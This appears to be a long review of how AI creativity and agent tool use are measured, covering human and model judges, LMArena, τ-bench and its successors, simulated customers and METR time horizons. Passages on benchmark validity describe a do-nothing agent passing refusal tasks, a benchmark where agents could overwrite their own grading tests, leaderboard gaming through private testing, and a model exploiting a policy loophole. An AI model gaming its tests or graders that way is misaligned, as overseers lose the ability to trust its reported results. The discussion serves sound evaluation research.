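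Wang and Shen report that models from different companies also gave similar answers, such as variations on "cloud", "apple" and "computer". In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) looked at scientific ideas that models derived from recent papers. Models that don't reason before answering produced a narrow range of ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. But none of the models spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that an effect doesn't exist), which people do more freely.

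Pairing an AI system with a person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes a Penn State study that compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI system on brainstorming and creative writing. The people with AI produced more, but the human pairs had more diverse ideas. A test that scored only fluency, the number of ideas produced, would have favoured the people with AI.

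### Rare phrases

Other researchers look for novelty in the wording. They count how often each short run of words, called an n-gram, appears in a huge collection of text, and treat rare phrases as a sign of creativity. One such measure, the Creativity Index, is based on how much of a text already exists elsewhere.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether rarer phrases are more creative in *Death of the Novel(ty)*. They had 26 professional writers read passages from *New Yorker* fiction and from two models, OLMo and OLMo-2. The models' training data is public, so the researchers could calculate how rare each phrase was. A phrase counted as creative if a writer found it novel, sensible on its own and suited to its context. The study collected 8,618 ratings, including some from a smaller test of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1.

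Raters judged phrases in the rarest quarter to be creative only about 9% of the time. In one passage, GPT-5 described blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", a rare phrase that did not suit its context. Conversely, a quarter of the creative phrases were less rare than average, including a human author's line, "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

The writers judged only about 7% of all the phrases to be novel, so the 91% figure is not as bad as it sounds. Rarity did carry some information, since an increase of one standard deviation in rarity nearly doubled the odds that a writer would judge a phrase creative.

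A more serious problem is that rarity means different things in human and machine writing. In the human passages, rare phrases suited their context as often as common ones. In the OLMo passages, rarer phrases were less likely to fit, and the effect was larger for OLMo-2, the newer and bigger model. A model's ill-fitting sentence could therefore get the same score for rare wording as a person's fresh image.

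### Separating quality, novelty and diversity

Hou and colleagues designed CreativityPrism to keep such differences visible. It combines eight existing tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing, and mathematics and programming, and it reports three scores:

- Quality is how well an answer does its job. For a program, this means that it runs and solves the problem.
- Novelty is how far an answer departs from the usual ones. A program scores well if its method differs from the reference solutions.
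- Diversity is how widely a model's valid answers vary.

Random words would score well on novelty and diversity but badly on quality. Repeating one brilliant answer would give a model a low diversity score, even though the answer would score well on quality and novelty. Hou and colleagues convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 1, average the measures within each task, and then average the results across tasks.

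Of the 17 models tested, the largest ones led smaller open models by about 15% in creative writing and in mathematics and programming, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking. Models that did well on novelty often did no better on the other measures, and sometimes did worse, which a single creativity score would have hidden.

The three scores are still not fully separate. CreativityPrism counts the DAT as a measure of diversity, but the DAT measures variety within one list. In tests by Schapiro and colleagues, it didn't significantly predict variety across repeated answers. The meaning of novelty also depends on the task. It can be an unusual use for a bottle, a new way to reach a known mathematical result, or wording that is rare in training data. Hou and colleagues think this is why novelty scores from different fields agree so little, which makes the average of those scores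 hard to interpret.

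## Creativity: the case for human judges

A program can measure how far apart the words of a wedding toast are in meaning, but not whether the guests will find the toast funny. Many psychologists therefore hold that creative quality is whatever competent judges recognise as creative. In 1982 the American psychologist Teresa Amabile turned this view into a method, the consensual assessment technique. She defined a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative".

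### Amabile's method

Amabile gives judges neither a definition of creativity nor a marking scheme. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, list her main rules:

- Judges have experience in the field.
- Each judge works alone, without training or discussion.
- Judges rate each work relative to the others in the set, not against an absolute standard.
- Each judge sees the works in a different random order.

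When researchers use a new kind of task, they also have judges rate qualities such as technical skill, so they can check that the creativity ratings don't just measure how well made the work is.

Researchers who compare people with AI usually use blind judges, who aren't told who or what produced each work. Otherwise a judge who dislikes AI writing might mark a text down because it is labeled as AI-written.

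The method has no answer key, so its credibility rests on agreement. If ten poets independently favour the same poems, they are probably responding to something in the poems. Researchers often measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how consistent a panel's average rating is. A perfect score is 1, and the usual minimum is 0.70. Alpha rises with the number of judges, because their individual quirks cancel out. If *r* is the reliability of one judge's ratings, the reliability of the average of *k* judges is:

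*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, show why the number of judges matters. They asked 205 students to write a three-line science-fiction poem in ten minutes, then had ten published poets and 106 other students rate the poems. Alpha was 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students, but the students' figure fell to 0.58 when scaled to a panel of ten. By the formula above, one poet's ratings had a reliability of about 0.33 and one student's about 0.12, so about 37 students would be needed to match the consistency of ten poets.

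Even a large panel of students would be a poor substitute for the poets, because the two groups' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22. Both averages were consistent, so the low correlation mostly reflects differences in what the groups valued rather than random error.

Experts and novices don't always differ this much. Cseh and Jeffries cite research in which the two groups agreed more about short stories than about poems, and research in which they ranked films very similarly, although the experts gave much lower scores. Experts can also disagree with each other. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five expert judges of haiku agreed so little that the researchers left the ratings out of their analysis.

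### From choices to ratings

One judge's 4 out of 6 may be another's 5. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem by showing a judge two works and asking which is better. Researchers then usually measure agreement with kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 70% of pairs and guessing would produce agreement on 50%, kappa is 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 0.4.

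The Bradley–Terry model converts many such choices into ratings. It gives each competitor a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B depends only on their two strengths:

P(A beats B) = e^θ_A ÷ (e^θ_A + e^θ_B)

A program finds the model strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. Researchers can then compare two models that no judge has seen side by side.

Many leaderboards present the results on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If A wins a share *p* of its comparisons with B, the gap between them is:

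rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

A win rate of 50% gives a gap of zero, 62% gives about 85 points, and 82.7% gives about 272.

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, used the Bradley–Terry model to rate 16 language models on advertising ideas. They collected 11,012 comparisons from 678 people who work in advertising and marketing. DeepSeek Chat came first with a strength of 0.18, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, came last with −0.27. The difference of 0.45, or about 78 Elo points, means the best model would beat the worst only 61% of the time.

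This might mean that the models' ideas were about equally good, or that the professionals' tastes varied so much that even a clear improvement won few extra votes. American participants, for example, favoured OpenAI's o3, which British and Australian participants ranked lower. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish between these explanations because it gives each competitor a single strength and treats all disagreement between judges as chance.

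### Twenty-eight writers against three models

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared 28 trained writers with language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. All but one of the writers had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts, the main American degree in creative writing.

For each author, three writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage. Each wrote their own version of the passage in the author's voice, in 200 to 450 words. The writers had unlimited time, earned $75 per piece and produced 150 texts in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, and each wrote one text per author.

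The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate version further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and trained the model to turn the summaries back into the passages. They left out the passages that the writers were imitating.

The 28 writers were the expert judges, though none judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people from the United States and Britain. For each pair of texts, one written by a human and one by AI, the judges chose the better-written one without knowing which was which. In a separate task, they also saw the original passage and chose the text closer to it in style. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority decided. The table shows how often the majority preferred the AI text.

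| AI text | Experts, quality | Lay judges, quality | Experts, style | Lay judges, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only prompted (150 pairs) | 17.3% | 56.0% | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| Model fine-tuned (90 pairs) | 62.2% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 80.0% |

Experts judging quality preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, but they preferred the AI text in 62% of pairs after the models were fine-tuned. In Elo terms, human writing led by about 272 points before fine-tuning, and AI writing led by about 85 points after it.

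Majority votes exaggerate these gaps, because a modest preference shared by three judges looks larger when only the majority's choice is counted. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, analyse the individual choices instead. Their odds ratios imply that a single expert preferred the human text about 73% of the time when the models were only prompted, and the AI text 58% of the time after fine-tuning. Those rates correspond to gaps of about 175 and 55 points, so the reversal remains but is smaller.

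Chakrabarty and Dhillon write in their abstract that lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", but their results don't establish this for the prompted models. The judges' 56% preference for the AI texts across 150 pairs could be chance, and on style they leaned slightly towards the human texts. The analysis by Chakrabarty and colleagues is more convincing because it has 516 lay readers. They clearly favoured the prompted models' texts on quality but had no significant preference on style. They favoured the fine-tuned models' texts on both.

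The experiment has limits as a test of creativity. The summaries supplied the characters and events, so it tested prose more than invention. The texts were short, and the writers had to imitate another author's voice. The fine-tuned models had trained on each author's complete works, while the writers were given only 20 excerpts, though they could also draw on their own reading. But the models date from 2024, so the prompting results probably understate what current models can do.

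### Whose judgement counts

Lay judges and experts gave different kinds of reasons. Lay judges praised texts that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, imagery and whether the prose over-explained.

The experts also agreed with each other much more than the lay judges did. Their kappa for quality was 0.41 for the prompted texts and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, while the lay judges' kappas for quality and style in the two analyses ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. On Amabile's definition, this is a reason to trust the experts, because the lay judges barely agree on what is good. But low agreement among readers isn't necessarily error, since people who buy novels have different tastes. An average over hundreds of them can still show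 which of two texts would please more readers. A publisher could reasonably consult experts to choose a prizewinner and lay readers to choose a beach read.

Experts may also have penalised the prompted texts because they recognised the style as AI writing, even though the judging was blind. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted texts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted texts, those with higher detection scores did worse with experts. Clichés explained only about a sixth of that effect, and all three stylistic features that Chakrabarty and colleagues measured explained about a quarter. The rest could be prejudice against AI writing or other flaws that the experts noticed.

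The experts favoured the AI texts produced after fine-tuning, so these results are hard to dismiss as prejudice. Several were dismayed to learn what they had chosen. In a later interview, one worried that they had looked "primarily for just readability" and chosen an easier text over a more unusual one. The experiment therefore supports using expert judges, but not the belief that they will always prefer human writing.

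### Votes from the public

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, uses pairwise comparison on a huge scale. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one answer before learning the models' names. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes ratings on an Elo-like scale, with separate ratings for categories such as creative writing.

The site's raters are whoever chooses to visit, and each pair of answers usually gets a single vote, so the site can't measure agreement between raters as Amabile's method requires. Its advantages are new requests, which are hard to memorise in advance, and enough votes to detect small differences between models. A high rating shows that the site's visitors tend to prefer a model's answers, but not necessarily that the model is more creative.

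Visitors also respond to presentation. In August 2024, LMArena's researchers added the length and formatting of answers to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how people would vote if those features were equal. Length had by far the largest influence. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment can overcorrect, because a longer story may win for its better-developed plot.

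Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that LMArena let some large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical error of 10 points, the highest-rated one would score about 20 points too high by chance. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them tune their models to its visitors' preferences.

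LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public and open to every developer, and that developers should be free to release the version people like best. It objected that the critics' simulation treated the versions as equally good when real ones differ. It also pointed out that the largest training benefit the critics reported, a 112% improvement, was on a different benchmark, graded by a language model.

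The reply is reasonable on the last point, and new votes after a model's release should reduce the effect of a lucky start. But they can't remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to the voters' preferences. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second on LMArena. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

### Language models as judges

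Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers replace them with model judges. This approach still defines quality as what a good judge recognises, but it works only if the model's judgments match people's.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, tested this on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. In each pair, one story had received clearly more upvotes even though it was posted later and so had less time to collect them. The more popular story was longer in 65% of the original pairs, so Fein and colleagues removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular.

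Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best off-the-shelf judge, picking the more popular story in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Small models that Fein and colleagues had trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. Upvotes are only a rough measure of quality, since people also vote for jokes or to be kind, so even an excellent critic might score well below 100%.

The judges did worse on new stories written by AI. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, and used their best trained judge to pick the best and worst of 64 stories for each prompt. Human readers preferred the story the judge ranked best 57% of the time and the one it ranked worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting the readers' choices. Individual readers' choices vary more than upvote totals, so some drop from 78% was likely. But 57% is still disappointing, because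 the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two popular ones.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 200 stories. People wrote half of the stories, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the rest. Volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities, as did Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

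The volunteers gave the human and AI stories similar scores for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27. Llama gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a perfect 5. Among the human stories, the rank correlation between Llama's scores and the volunteers' was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The Creativity Index, which rewards wording that doesn't appear elsewhere, also did badly. Its correlation with human ratings of creativity across all the stories was 0.07.

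Tutone and colleagues conclude that neither kind of automatic score can stand in for people. But their human ratings are a weak standard, because each story received only 2.2 ratings on average. If the volunteers agreed with each other as little as the students who rated science-fiction poems, even a judge that matched their shared taste perfectly would correlate only about 0.5 with the stories' average ratings. Most volunteers were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Anyone who read those translations was partly rating AI prose, which may have hidden a difference between the human and AI stories.

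Llama's perfect scores are a more serious problem, because a judge that gives every AI story the top mark can't rank the models that wrote them. Llama wrote none of the stories, so a general preference for the style of AI writing fits the result better than "self-preference", the term Tutone and colleagues use. Llama 3.3 is also an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current judges would perform.

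Other researchers have found that model judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, their own writing and text they find easy to predict. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the effect of position, but the other biases need separate corrections.

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked at where such habits come from. They tested two families of small open models at several stages of training, from the base model to the finished assistant. The later training made the models' own stories more predictable. It barely changed how much they favoured predictable stories as judges, but it made them more swayed by the length of the stories and the order in which they were presented.

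The wording of the question also mattered. Nik Khah and Bahreini checked each judge by asking it to compare a story with the same words in random order. All of them passed when asked which text was "better". When asked which was "more creative", every judge with the later training failed, and one picked the scrambled version 87% of the time. Random words also do well on word-distance tests of creativity, so replacing a formula with a model judge doesn't necessarily remove that weakness. Larger models may well pass this check, which is easy to run on any judge before using it.

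In advertising, Bhat and colleagues found that the rankings of three model judges agreed only weakly and inconsistently with those of professionals. The evidence supports using model judges to screen large numbers of texts if people check a sample of the same kind of work, but not using them alone to decide whether people or AI systems write more creatively.

### Readers who want different things

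People who judge the same kind of writing also reach opposite conclusions about AI. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that these conflicts come largely from real differences in what readers value. They combined five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and computed 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict that reader's choices and recorded which features it relied on most.

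The readers fell into two groups. Readability and sentence structure mattered most to the first group, mostly lay readers, while the variety of themes, rhythm and changes in emotional tone mattered more to the second, mostly experts. Literature students were split between the two. The programs had no information about the readers' expertise, so the match between the groups and the readers' backgrounds is some evidence that experts read differently.

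The rate at which readers preferred AI texts varied enormously between datasets:

| Readers | Human texts | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Film synopses by average writers | 57.6% |
| Literature students | Stories by writing students | 23.0% |
| Critics | Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| Critics and professional writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

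Differences between readers can't fully explain the results, because the human-written stories also get stronger further down the table. Business students might have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too. The two groups of readers could also partly reflect which stories each person read, since a program can learn that a reader cares about rhythm only if those stories differ in rhythm.

The imitation experiment avoids this confusion because experts and lay judges read the same texts. They disagreed sharply about the quality of the prompted models' writing, which supports the claim that readers value different things. Once the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI texts, lay judges by a wider margin.

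## Tool use: the case for simulated tasks with automatic checks

A flight booking is either cancelled or still active, whereas readers can reasonably disagree about which of two stories is better. Many researchers who test agents therefore build a small simulated business, let the agent work in it, and have a program inspect the records afterwards. They judge the agent by the final records because there can be many correct ways to complete a task. The agent can ask its questions in any order and any words, as long as the right records change and no others do.

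### From single calls to finished tasks

An agent uses a tool by writing a function call, a short command with a name and some arguments. For example, `cancel_reservation(JK9O19)` tells an airline's system to cancel booking JK9O19. Early tests of tool use, such as the original Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gave a model a list of functions and a request that contained all the necessary details, then checked whether the model wrote the right call.

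Failures on such a test are easy to diagnose, since either the function or an argument is wrong. But the test leaves out most of what an airline employee does before making the function call, which is to find out which booking the customer means, read the rules, and decide whether to cancel it.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, included these steps. They work at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and they built a simulated shop with 115 tasks and a simulated airline with 50. The airline has five parts:

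- a written policy, which the agent receives at the start
- a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations
- 13 tools, six of which change the database
- a simulated customer, played by a language model with private instructions about who it is and what it wants
- a stored list of the changes that a correct agent would make, hidden from the agent

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a copy in which only the correct changes have been made. The score is:

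reward = (1 if the databases match, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave the required information, otherwise 0)

For the second part, the program searches the agent's messages for particular strings, such as a price the customer asked about.

This method requires each task to have exactly one right outcome, so the customer's instructions must specify every choice, such as which card to use. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and looked for ambiguities in the tasks that the agent rarely or never solved.

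### One refund request

Suppose a customer wants her money back for an economy ticket because her plans have changed. In the simulation it is 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. The policy lets anyone cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy passengers can cancel only if they have travel insurance and a reason it covers, such as illness or bad weather.

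A correct agent might proceed like this:

1. It asks for her user ID, her reservation number and her reason for cancelling.
2. It looks up the reservation and finds that she booked at 6 p.m. on 14 May.
3. It works out that 21 hours have passed, so she can cancel.
4. It describes the cancellation and asks her to confirm.
5. It calls the cancellation tool and tells her that the refund will take five to seven business days.

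The database now lists the booking as cancelled and is otherwise unchanged, so the agent passes.

If she had booked on 12 May without insurance, the correct response would be to refuse, which would leave the database unchanged. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce the policy, so an agent that gave in when she mentioned her gold membership would be able to cancel the booking. The database would then differ from the correct final state, and the agent would fail.

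Unlike VAL, the program that checks every step of a formal plan, τ-bench checks only the result. An agent that cancels an eligible booking without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this but prefer a fast, objective check to noisy human judgement.

Removing the written rules from the agent's instructions lowered GPT-4o's airline score from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its shop score only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The shop tasks are therefore weak evidence that an agent follows written rules, since it can score nearly as well using common sense alone.

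### Customers with tools of their own

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything, but a customer whose phone stops working may have to change its settings themselves. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose simulated customers have 30 tools of their own, including ones for reading the phone's status bar and switching off airplane mode. If a customer's mobile data fails because roaming is disabled and airplane mode is on, the agent can enable roaming itself but has to get the customer to switch off airplane mode. A program then checks whether the phone works.

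Barres and colleagues had a program assemble these tasks from small building blocks. Each block contains a fault, the actions that repair it and a condition that must hold afterwards. The program confirms that each task stays unsolved until every repair is done. It produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

To measure the added difficulty of working through a customer, the researchers also gave agents all the tools and a written summary of the problem, with no customer involved. GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points better this way, and o4-mini 25 points better. The difference partly reflects functional theory of mind, the ability to act well in response to others, but it also reflects the difficulty of a longer conversation and any mistakes the simulated customer makes.

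### Finding answers and finding tools

GAIA, a 2023 benchmark for general assistants, consists of questions that can require searching the web, reading files and combining the results, with no customer to serve or company policy to follow. A program compares the agent's short answer with a stored one. GAIA therefore tests whether an agent can find things out, but not whether it can change records safely or recognise a request it should refuse.

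The Model Context Protocol is a common format for connecting tools to any language model. Agents that use it may have far more tools available than a τ-bench agent, which gets a short, fixed list. MCP Atlas tests agents with tools connected through the protocol. Its requests don't name the tools, so an agent first has to work out which ones it needs. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 includes both MCP Atlas and τ²-bench.

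### The agent that did nothing

Automatic checks are only useful if they check the right thing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for this. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that a positive grade shows that the agent succeeded. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers both conditions, as well as how openly benchmark makers report their methods and known flaws.

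τ-bench failed on task validity. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In those 38% of tasks the right act is to refuse, and silence leaves the database in the same state as a well-explained refusal.

A good agent earns those 38 points by refusing properly, and GPT-4o must have lost some of them by making changes it shouldn't have made, so it would be wrong to treat every airline score as 38 points too high. But the scores are easy to misread. An agent that refused correctly every time and scored 80% overall would have completed only 42 of every 62 tasks that required a change, or 68%.

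Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in their reporting. The faults varied greatly in size:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents could overwrite the tests that graded them | A score of 100% was possible without solving anything |
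| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Test inputs varied too little | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
| WebArena (using websites) | Graders ignored irrelevant text and accepted some empty answers | Scores overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Real websites changed, breaking 13 of 46 browser tasks | One agent's browser score understated by 28 points |

The count of seven in ten gives a small error in WebArena the same weight as a complete failure in SWE-Lancer, so it is a poor guide to how wrong a typical score is. The SWE-Lancer result shows what an agent could do, but it doesn't show that any tested model did it. The OSWorld fault supports the case for simulation, because a stored copy of the websites would not have changed.

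### Repairs and current scores

τ-bench had many faults in individual tasks too. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Princeton now bases its main results on a cleaned set of the other 26.

Better models can also expose new faults in a test by finding solutions its makers missed. The airline's policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it allows passengers to upgrade the ticket, and upgraded tickets can be changed. Claude Opus 4.5 found this route and failed the task because the answer key required a refusal. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model stopped doing this when the policy stated its intent more explicitly. The written policy permitted the upgrade, though an airline might well regard it as a loophole, so the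 grade reflects a gap in the policy more than a lack of ability.

In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench with corrections to the older tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement credits many of them to outside audits, especially one by Amazon, and to contributors including Anthropic. The project's code page, *tau2 bench*, reports more than 75 fixes. These fixes removed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, repaired impossible constraints and specified what customers should do when their first choice isn't available.

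None of these categories covers an agent that does nothing, so such an agent can probably still pass tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database. The telecom repair tasks avoid this problem because each phone starts out broken. For the other tasks, a simple remedy would be to report a do-nothing agent's score beside the other agents' scores.

τ³-bench also has voice conversations and a simulated bank with 698 policy documents, some of which mention tools that the agent isn't otherwise told about. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 solved about 25% of the banking tasks. Performance rose only to about 40% when Sierra supplied the documents needed for each task, so finding the right document was not the main difficulty.

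Later models have done better. Qwen3.8 Max ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* ranking with 51.3%, narrowly ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. On the older airline tasks, Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9% on 29 October 2026, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* page. The telecom tasks are now almost too easy to be useful for comparing leading models. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

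In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA. This benchmark has a private set of 657 business workflows in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, according to the newsletter The Code.

### When the customer makes the mistake

A simulated customer can make an agent fail by making a mistake, such as asking for the wrong flight. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played both agent and customer. The customer made a mistake in 47% of the airline conversations and 16% of the telecom ones. The mistake made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 6% of the telecom ones, so even a flawless agent would have scored only about 87% on the airline tasks.

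Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the customer's tools, which tie what it says to the actual state of the phone. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, reached the opposite result with other models as customers. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.8 write criteria based on the customer's instructions, then grade the customer's behaviour against them:

fidelity = conversations in which the customer met every criterion ÷ all conversations

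All seven models that played the customer had their lowest fidelity in telecom. In one conversation, the customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never used the tool to do so. The most common violation was volunteering information before the agent asked for it, which the instructions forbid.

Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that simulated the customer. GPT-5.5's average score over the four τ³ domains ranged from 64% to 80%, and its airline score ranged from 64% to 92%. About half of the range in the average comes from one weak customer, GPT-5.4-mini. With the other six, the average was between 72% and 80%. Each airline score also has a typical error of about six points, because it comes from one attempt at each of 50 tasks. Even so, a small lead on a leaderboard is weak evidence that one model is better if the models faced different simulated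 customers.

Few of these violations show up in the final score. At least one occurred in 24.4% of the conversations in which GPT-5.5 succeeded. When customers volunteered information too early, GPT-5.5's success rate barely changed, but it made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation, so it passed while doing less of the work the test was meant to include.

A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1%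 were short, compared with 29% of people's.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode", partly because they supply so much information up front. Jain and Sandhu's results cast doubt on that part of the explanation, since early disclosure hardly affected success. Some of the gap may instead come from the participants' mistakes. If a person forgets to ask for one of three changes, the final database is wrong and the agent fails.

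The participants also often disagreed with the automatic grades. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Many of the original tasks had faulty answer keys, so some of the program's grades were wrong. But customers aren't ideal judges either, because someone who gets a refund that the policy forbids may be satisfied.

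Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured how well simulated customers predict results with real ones at different levels of difficulty. They sorted shop tasks into six levels, according to how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, and had people attempt three tasks from each level. Their calibration error is a weighted average of the gaps:

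calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* × |success with people − success with simulated customers| at level *i*

Here *wᵢ* is the share of people's attempts at that level. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 points. The agent never solved the hardest tasks with a simulated customer, but it solved them 30.8% of the time with people.

Part of this error would appear even with a perfect simulation. A task that an agent solves 20% of the time has a 33% chance of five failures in a row (0.8⁵), so some tasks in the hardest group were probably there by bad luck. The overall difference was also small. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with simulated customers. The 50% figure follows from choosing equal numbers of tasks at each level.

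The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Its calibration error was also larger for the second group, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Luck in sorting the tasks can't explain these differences, because the groups drew from the same 18 tasks. A benchmark with one kind of simulated customer would not show them.

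Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with human customers to see whether the agents' ranking holds. This would keep most of the savings from simulation. In the original τ-bench, a simulated customer cost about 23 cents per shop task.

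## Tool use: the case for measuring real work

An airline considering an agent for refunds can learn something from a simulated booking system, but it mainly wants to know how much of its own work the agent could finish. Some researchers therefore prefer to test agents on tasks that people are paid to do, or to study what happens when people use agents at work. Grading is slower and more expensive this way, but the results are easier to relate to a job.

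### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It isn't how long the agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

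According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an estimate takes three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8)).
2. The agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
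3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time.

The curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* × log₂(*t* ÷ *h*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls with each doubling of task length. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to 16.

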